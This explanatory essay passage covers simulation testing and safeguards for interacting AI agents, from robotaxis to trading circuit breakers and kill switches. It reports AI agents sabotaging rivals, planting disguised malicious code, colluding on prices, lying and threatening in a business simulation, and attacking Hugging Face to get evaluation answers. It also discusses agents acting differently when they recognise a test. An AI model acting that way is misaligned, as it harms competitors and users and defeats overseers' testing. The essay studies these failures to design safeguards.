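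The university reports that the method cut the miles needed for testing by 99.99%, which would be a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000. Either reduction would make the 275-million-mile test in Kalra and Paddock's calculation feasible. By 2026 the approach had become part of the standard literature, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites it as evidence that learning programs can actively expose a car's failures.

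These virtual drivers came from recorded traffic, so the simulation was limited to dangers that somebody had recorded. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, can generate situations that nobody has recorded. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to generate scenes a user can move around in. An engineer can describe a scene in words, change the road layout, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different action. The model then generates what the car's cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) would detect. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it.

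Three months after Waymo published a generated scene of a flooded street, one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo hasn't said whether it trained or tested the cars on generated floods, so the accident doesn't prove that the simulations failed, but it does show that a company can be able to simulate a danger without being prepared for it. Waymo also gives no figures for how closely the generated scenes match real sensor readings. Coordination matters most in long scenes, such as two vehicles negotiating a narrow lane. Waymo says these are harder to generate stably, though a more efficient version of the model helps.

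### Staging societies of AI agents

Simulations of aircraft and cars rely on physics that engineers understand well. Simulations of language-model agents depend much more on how the agents act, which researchers usually learn by putting real models into an invented setting. The European Central Bank did this in its simulated fund run, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a series of such experiments, all with Claude models.

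| Set-up | Result | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game | Older models produce hundreds of code changes that they never combine | Miscoordination |
| Four agents choose between two options, each holding some of the facts | Most models' groups usually choose wrongly | Miscoordination |
| Agents send jobs to a system with limited capacity | They flood it with requests | Conflict over a shared resource |
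| Three to eight sellers set prices | They agree on minimum prices by the third round | Collusion |
| Three agents must each convert one program to a different language | They sabotage one another | Conflict |

In the game-building test, swarms of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but merged few of them into the shared code. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged their changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference.

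The four-agent test is the closest to the routing agents' problem because its agents shared a goal and could talk to each other. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Communication alone was not enough, because the agents also had to recognise which facts the others lacked, and the others had to give those facts more weight than the apparent consensus. The result suggests that a more capable model can be much better at this.

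The flooded job queue looks like an unplanned crisis. With no other way to coordinate, agents wrote programs that requested a place in the queue up to 30 times a second, which was a sensible way for each agent to get its own work done. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The experiment with three languages resembled a wargame, an exercise in which opposing sides play out a conflict. Nobody told the agents about one another at the start. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and locked accounts, killed rival programs and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, sometimes after locking the others out, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

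Other simulations run longer or give agents more freedom. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened competitors and refused refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, where AI agents run rival businesses. In the AI Village, agents pursue a shared goal with their own computers, email and a group chat. Kozobarich writes about following the Village as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents use ordinary software, which makes the Village more realistic than a scripted game but harder to repeat under identical conditions.

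### Whether the simulator contains the cause

In Lee and colleagues' simulator, pilots always obey an advisory after a fixed delay. The Tupolev's crew never obeyed its advisory, so no search of that simulator could have found the Überlingen collision as it happened. The simulator also leaves out the "traffic, traffic" warning that comes before an advisory, which makes sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft look more likely than they are. Both simplifications are reasonable in a test of the software, but a test of how the software, pilots and controllers work together would need to include controllers and pilots who sometimes disobey.

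A computer-generated street scene shows what one car would perceive. In the San Francisco blackout, the backlog built up among Waymo's remote workers, so a simulator without them could show a car making 10,000 correct crossings at junctions where the traffic lights were out and still not show the backlog.

Developers can look for gaps like these by checking whether their simulator could have produced each known incident. This won't reveal causes that nobody has encountered yet, but a simulator that can't reproduce past failures will probably miss future ones too.

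### Whether simulated partners behave like real ones

The encounter model is probably realistic because it was built from recordings of real flights, and Lee and colleagues tested the actual ACAS X program rather than an imitation. A firm testing its routing agent could ask the other firms for copies of their agents. If they refuse, it has to use substitutes, and the obvious choice is more copies of its own model.

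Anthropic's experiments mostly used copies of the same model, which behaved very much alike. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents in the world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. This variety might make a flooded queue less severe, since some agents would wait. It might also cause failures that identical agents never have, such as the clash between the American and Indian driving rules.

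An agent's partners also change when developers release new versions. Anthropic traced the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Two versions of one model can therefore treat competitors very differently, and a simulated market can go out of date as quickly as an operating record.

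### Whether agents recognise the test

ACAS X responds to the same inputs in the same way whether they come from an aircraft or a simulator. A language model, however, may infer that it is being tested if a scenario is implausibly tidy or includes three disasters within ten minutes. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It matters if the model then behaves differently than it would in a real emergency.

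Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. The usual worry is that it will behave better. For example, it might let ambulances pass in a test but put its own deliveries first when nobody seems to be grading it. In contrast, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to obtain the answers to their evaluation, so they evidently knew they were in one, and this gave them a reason to attack.

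A model's written reasoning offers some evidence of whether it believes a simulation is real, but the evidence is weak because a model can suspect a test without writing so. In the experiment with three languages, Mythos Preview considered cutting off the other agents' access and described this as "potentially harmful to real colleagues". In that run, at least, it reasoned as though the stakes were real.

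Researchers can also run two versions of a scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare the results. If the agents jam the bridge in 5% of runs with the signs and 20% of runs without them, the 5% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often they would jam it in a real flood. The comparison measures only the effect of the signs that the researchers thought to remove.

Crises make this problem harder because they are unusual, so even a perfect simulation of a flood may look staged to an agent. An agent might also mistake a real flood for an exercise, much as the agent at PocketOS mistook live data for a test environment.

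### Whether a real event can check the result

Aviation organizations can compare their simulators with recorded flights, as Eurocontrol did after the Überlingen collision. Developers of self-driving cars can compare simulated crash rates with those on the road, at least for crashes that happen often enough to measure their rate.

There are far fewer large stoppages to check a simulator against. Waymo could set a simulator to the conditions of December 2025 and see whether the backlog appears. This would be a fair test only if Waymo's engineers had built the simulator from earlier, smaller outages, because anyone can adjust a model until it reproduces an event they already know about.

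Anthropic's experiment with three languages began with behaviour that its staff had seen in real use. That makes the conflict more credible but doesn't show that the proportions of force and truce are right. There is no real event to compare with a simulated flood involving several firms' agents. The developers could test the simulator by having it predict how traffic will divide the next time one bridge closes for repairs. If the prediction is wrong, they should not trust the simulator in a flood, but even if it is right, they still won't know what happens once the bridges are over capacity.

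Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects evidence of how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. A similar record of what each simulator predicted and what then happened would help developers judge how much to trust the next simulator.

### From possible failures to failure rates

A single simulated failure can be enough to show that a system can fail. Once three simulated aircraft have kept flying towards one another, engineers know that coordinating in pairs has a gap, and they can study it without knowing how often it will matter. They still need to check that the failure could happen in real flight, because in one of Lee and colleagues' simulated near collisions, the aircraft started from positions that they may never be able to reach outside the simulation.

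Estimating how often a system *will* fail also requires knowing *p*(*x*), the real frequency of each situation. Importance sampling can't supply this, because its weights are calculated from *p*(*x*). Suppose simulations show that the routing agents fail in 2% of floods when the traffic feed is live and 60% when it is stale. If the feed goes stale in one flood in 20, the agents will fail in 4.9% of floods. If it goes stale in half of them, they will fail in 31%. More simulation can refine the 2% and the 60%, but estimating how often the feed goes stale in a flood requires experience of real floods, or of the feed under similar strain.

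A test with no failures has the same weakness. If the agents handle 10,000 simulated floods without failing, the zero-failure bound puts their failure rate in *simulated* floods below 0.03%. But if the developers think there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out a cause that would make the agents fail every time, the risk in a real flood could still be about 10%. Another 10,000 runs of the same simulator would not reduce that risk.

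## Safeguards designed before the crisis

A simulator may leave out the cause of the next crisis, but developers can still limit the harm. For example, the city's firms could agree that their agents will together send no more than 1,500 vehicles an hour over any one bridge. This cap prevents a jam whether the agents choose the same bridge because they share a model, read a stale traffic feed or copy one another. A rule for a specific scenario, such as "if the two northern bridges flood, send the buses to the middle one", may work better in that scenario, but it is useless if the middle bridge floods too.

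Like the cap, automatic halts, spare capacity and isolation (preventing one part's failure from spreading to others) limit harm without requiring designers to predict its cause. Designers still have to predict what to measure, however. A cap on vehicles would not have protected the database PocketOS lost, and 1,500 vehicles an hour is too many for a bridge with a lane closed.

### Finding unsafe interactions without accident data

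Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), described in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), is a method for deciding what to guard against before anything has gone wrong. It starts with the outcomes people want to avoid and works back to the instructions that could cause them, so it can find accidents in which every part works as designed.

Suppose a bus company's fuel agent and repairs agent pay from one account with a joint limit of $100,000 a day. On an ordinary day each spends about $20,000, so they don't reach the limit and the developers learn nothing about it. In a flood, the fuel agent tries to buy $60,000 of diesel and the repairs agent tries to buy $70,000 of pumps.

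1. *Name the losses and the hazards that lead to them.* The company could spend money it doesn't have, or its buses could stand idle for lack of something it could afford. The hazards are that the two agents together exceed the limit, and that an urgent payment waits while there is money left.
2. *Draw who controls what, and what each one knows.* A finance manager sets the limit. Each agent reads the remaining balance from a ledger and tells the bank to pay. The bank reports the payment to the ledger two minutes later. The drawing reveals that neither agent can see a payment the other has just ordered.
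3. *Ask how each instruction could be unsafe.* STPA uses four standard questions, which the table applies to the instruction "pay".
4. *Work out what could lead to each unsafe instruction.* Both agents might read a balance of $100,000 within the same two minutes. An agent might also receive an error message and pay twice, or the manager might raise the limit and tell only one agent.

| How "pay" could be unsafe | Example in the flood |
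|---|---|
| An agent doesn't give the instruction | The repairs agent leaves the money for diesel, and the fuel agent leaves it for pumps |
| An agent gives it when it shouldn't | The fuel agent pays $60,000 just after the repairs agent has paid $70,000 |
| An agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | A routine order for tyres goes through before the pumps |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A repeating order keeps buying diesel after the tanks are full |

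The developers then turn the answers into requirements. To stop the overspending, the ledger could check the balance and set the money aside in a single step, before the agent pays. Once the ledger has set aside $70,000 for the repairs agent, only $30,000 is available to the fuel agent.

Applying the four questions to this fix exposes another fault. If the repairs agent crashes after setting the money aside, nobody can use that money. The ledger should release it only after the bank confirms that it has cancelled the payment. If the ledger released the money after ten minutes instead, a payment that took twelve could go through after the fuel agent had claimed the same money. The company also has to decide beforehand whether pumps or diesel matter more, because $100,000 won't buy both.

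This analysis didn't require an accident. Asking about late instructions would also have pointed to the slow program in the AWS outage, which wrote its plan long after checking it, though that is easy to notice in hindsight. STPA doesn't estimate how likely a failure is, and it can miss anything that people leave off the drawing. Rival firms may be unwilling to show one another enough of their systems to complete the drawing.

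### What each safeguard assumes

*Precedence rules* determine whose instruction takes priority, as in aviation, where a rule now covers cases when a collision-avoidance advisory contradicts an air traffic controller. They work only if everyone knows the same rule, and they need a tie-breaker for parties with equal priority. For example, a rule that ambulances go first doesn't help when two ambulances meet head-on in a single lane.

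*Rate and exposure limits* cap the harm an agent can do before somebody stops it. If an agent can make two payments a minute of at most $500 each, and people take ten minutes to stop it, it can misspend up to $10,000. But a thousand copies with the same fault can misspend up to $10 million in those ten minutes, so the agents also need a limit on their combined spending.

A limit also needs a mechanism to enforce it. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, made about four million unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit that was not connected to any automatic control.

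*Automatic halts* work only if stopping is safe, which it may not be for a robotaxi in a live lane. They also need to cover every relevant agent. If only one firm's agents stop at a crowded bridge, other firms' agents will fill the gap.

*Reserved human capacity* has to be large enough for a day when everybody needs help at once. In the earlier blackout calculation, ten remote workers could keep up with about 200 robotaxis. A company could limit its fleet to fewer than 200 in any area that shares a power supply, or have more workers on call. If 50 cities share a reserve, it may run out when one storm hits several of them.

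*Emergency channels* are useful only if the line works, someone answers, and that person has the authority to act. Before the Überlingen collision, technicians had disconnected the lines that controllers in Karlsruhe needed to warn Zurich. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that Beijing had declined a call from the US defence secretary. A channel between companies' agents also needs a way to verify who is calling, because a false report of a collapsed bridge could itself cause a traffic jam.

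Drills can reveal a dead phone line or an unenforced limit before an emergency. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and its operators send test messages every hour. Developers can also hold drills far more often than floods occur. By the zero-failure bound, 29 successful weekly drills would show in seven months that an emergency stop fails less than one time in ten. This result applies only to the conditions of the drills, so 29 drills on quiet Sunday mornings would provide little evidence that the stop works when the phone network is overloaded.

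### The Flash Crash of 2010

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts in several crises. Traders have opposing aims, so a crash isn't strictly miscoordination, but halting rival firms' trading programs poses many of the same difficulties as halting rival firms' routing agents.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

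1. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but ended up holding only about 200 more.
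3. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. At 2:45:28 pm, after the price had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes, the Chicago futures exchange's automatic control paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

The people who designed this pause didn't have to foresee that a mutual fund would sell so much so fast. They also didn't need to know the cause of the crash, which is still disputed. In 2015, American authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. Nobody can be sure that the five-second pause ended the fall, because the afternoon can't be rerun without it.

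Trading in individual shares had no comparable halt across all exchanges. A halt for the whole stock market existed, but the market never fell far enough to trigger it. Many firms' programs stopped trading when they detected abnormal prices. This protected each firm but left few buyers, and some shares sold for a cent while others went for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

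That June, regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares, and in 2013 they began to replace them with price bands, known as "limit up–limit down". For a large company's shares, the band usually runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price of the last five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes to give people time to judge whether the price makes sense.

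### The halts of August 2015

On 24 August 2015, after share prices fell steeply in Asia, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to an SEC research note. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Some of these funds fell by more than a third within minutes, although the shares they held had fallen far less.

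Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares opened late or were halted, so market makers couldn't tell what the funds were worth or easily protect themselves against a loss. They offered much lower prices or withdrew. The funds then hit their own price bands and were halted too, and each new halt left market makers with one less price to go by.

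The bands could also delay a recovery. For example, a fund worth $95 might have dropped to $70. The bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day, so the price could rise at most 10% above the last average, to $77. If the fund could reopen no higher than the previous limit, it would have to halt at $77, about $85 and about $93 before it could return to $95.

Each halt followed a sensible rule for a single share or fund, but hundreds of halts at once removed information that traders needed. The exchanges later changed their rules so that the others wait for the exchange that lists a share to reopen trading in it. A city could create a similar problem by having every routing agent stop reporting its position whenever its data look unreliable. This would do little harm if one agent stopped, but during a flood most of them might stop at once.

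### China's circuit breaker of 2016

China introduced a rule for halting its whole stock market on 1 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the move reached 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell by 5% and trading halted. Within minutes of reopening, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January, both halts came so quickly that the market traded for less than 15 minutes all day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

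It blamed a "magnet effect", in which people sell faster as a halt approaches because they fear they won't be able to sell later. The fall that ended trading for the day was only two percentage points larger than the one that triggered the 15-minute pause, so anyone who still held shares after the pause had good reason to sell quickly. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that the prospect of a halt can lower prices and make the halt more likely.

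Four days in one market can't show how much of the selling the rule caused. China's currency was also weakening, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire that week. A similar rule worked better in the United States, where the stages are further apart. Trading stops for 15 minutes after a fall of 7%, for another 15 after 13%, and for the rest of the day after 20%. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the market hit the 7% threshold on four days but never reached 13%.

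A cap on a bridge could have its own magnet effect. If routing agents know that the bridge will close after 1,500 vehicles, each has a reason to send its vehicles early. The city could avoid the rush by allotting places by need rather than order of arrival.

### A stop for AI traders

The Bank of England, which oversees the stability of Britain's financial system, is considering a halt of this kind for AI agents, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. In her speech *Agents of change*, Deputy Governor Breeden (2026) warns that agents that react alike to the same trigger could make a market under stress more volatile. She asks whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

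The Bank is already studying the question with simulations. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank told Parliament in April it was analysing scenarios and rejected the charge that its approach was to "wait and see". Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, puts AI portfolio managers into an artificial market to find out which design features make them herd. Breeden says this work can also test whether a market-wide stop is needed. If so, the researchers should check for the problems of 2015 and 2016 by halting many assets at once and by telling the agents the threshold.

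Breeden also considers having one bank take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do since 2022. Important firms could also keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main ones quickly from scratch.

In September the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, argued that governments should begin with rigorous testing, before and after deployment, rather than regulation. The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) reports that he wants regulators to learn from incidents and near misses, and then establish "credible points of intervention". *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) presents this as a call for an emergency stop. Learning from near misses will help only if they happen before the first severe case, so the emergency stop shouldn't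 wait for them.

There may still be time to build safeguards. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found only limited use of AI agents in the functions most important to the financial system. The committee wants safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority. In an October survey, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to do things like execute trades or start payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

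The same survey found weaknesses in firms' backups. The three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of reported supplier relationships, so two firms that plan to cover for each other may depend on the same supplier. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told financial firms in October to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. It also said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Such reports would give regulators some of the corrective data that Bailey wants, if firms recognise their near misses.

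### Who can stop another organisation's agents

A central bank can aim to stop a whole market because exchanges already have to obey common rules. Most agents that meet elsewhere have no common authority over them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. The routing agents could belong to any of its three tiers.

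| Tier | Routing example | Who could order a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One firm's own agents | The firm |
| Federated governance | Several firms' agents under rules they have all accepted | Whoever the rules name |
| Open environments | A visitor's agent that none of the firms has dealt with | No central authority, though the bridge's operator can close the road |

Reid and colleagues argue that governance sufficient inside one organisation does not carry over to the other tiers, because the controls are no longer within that organisation's reach. A firm should work out which tier its system belongs to before deciding whether to deploy it. For instance, a bus company that relies on an emergency stop should find out whether it halts only the company's own agents. If a visitor's agents can still block a bridge, the city also needs a physical barrier or a police officer.

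Robotaxi companies can halt their own fleets, but they depend on city officials and emergency crews to deal with the consequences. Smith and fellow scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote workers and retrieval crews, roads blocked by robotaxis, and a public that has come to rely on the vehicles. They want developers and regulators to plan together, and especially to include local officials, who often have the least power despite knowing the most. In late 2024, a now-defunct committee that advised the US Department of Transportation recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies".

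Governments need a direct way to contact each other if one country's AI agents cause trouble in another. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Officials could use it to explain that an attack by an AI agent wasn't a deliberate act of the state, but this would work only if they had established that themselves and the other side believed them.

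Of the measures below, only the American trading halts were fully in force in late November 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Price bands and market-wide halts on American stock exchanges | In force |
| Market-wide stop for AI traders in Britain | The Bank of England is exploring it |
| Reports of AI near misses to the FCA | The FCA has said that its rules will extend to them |
| Controls for agents across organisations | Guidance, with no commitment from the Australian government |
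| Joint emergency planning for robotaxis | Recommendations |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Announced |

### Whether safeguards add new failures

Every safeguard is another part that can fail, and faults in one that people seldom use may go unnoticed for years. Charles Perrow made this objection to safety devices in general, and what happened in both stock markets supports it. Another example is from July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Breeden cites it as a case in which the repair itself caused the disruption.

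A safeguard can be worth having even if it sometimes does harm. Suppose a flood comes once in five years and the routing agents would turn it into a $10 million disaster. An emergency stop that prevents half of that harm saves an average of $1 million a year (0.2 × 0.5 × $10 million). If each false alarm costs $50,000, the city can have up to 20 a year before the stop costs more than it saves. Deployment is a good way to measure false alarms, because they happen on ordinary days. There is much less evidence for the guess that the stop would prevent half the harm, and drills are the main way to check it.

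Developers can introduce the stop in stages. At first it only records when it would have acted, and people compare those moments with what the traffic was doing. Next it controls a few vehicles in one district at a quiet hour, with someone ready to override it. Only then does it cover the city. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) also recommends testing that gradually increases exposure to harm, though only for agents that a single organisation controls. CrowdStrike sent its update to customers everywhere at once and later promised to release such updates in stages.

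Introducing a safeguard in stages does not replace the experience of a crisis either. American exchanges began phasing in the price bands as a pilot programme in April 2013, but more than two years of mostly ordinary trading didn't prepare them for August 2015. A drill might have prepared them if they had halted several hundred shares and funds together on test systems, with market makers taking part, and then tried to reopen them. Breeden describes a similar exercise that the Bank of England has already run, in which firms respond to an imagined shock over several rounds and learn as they go what the others have done. The routing firms could do the same with their agents, first in a simulator and then with real vehicles on a Sunday morning, when the city can close two bridges without trapping an ambulance.
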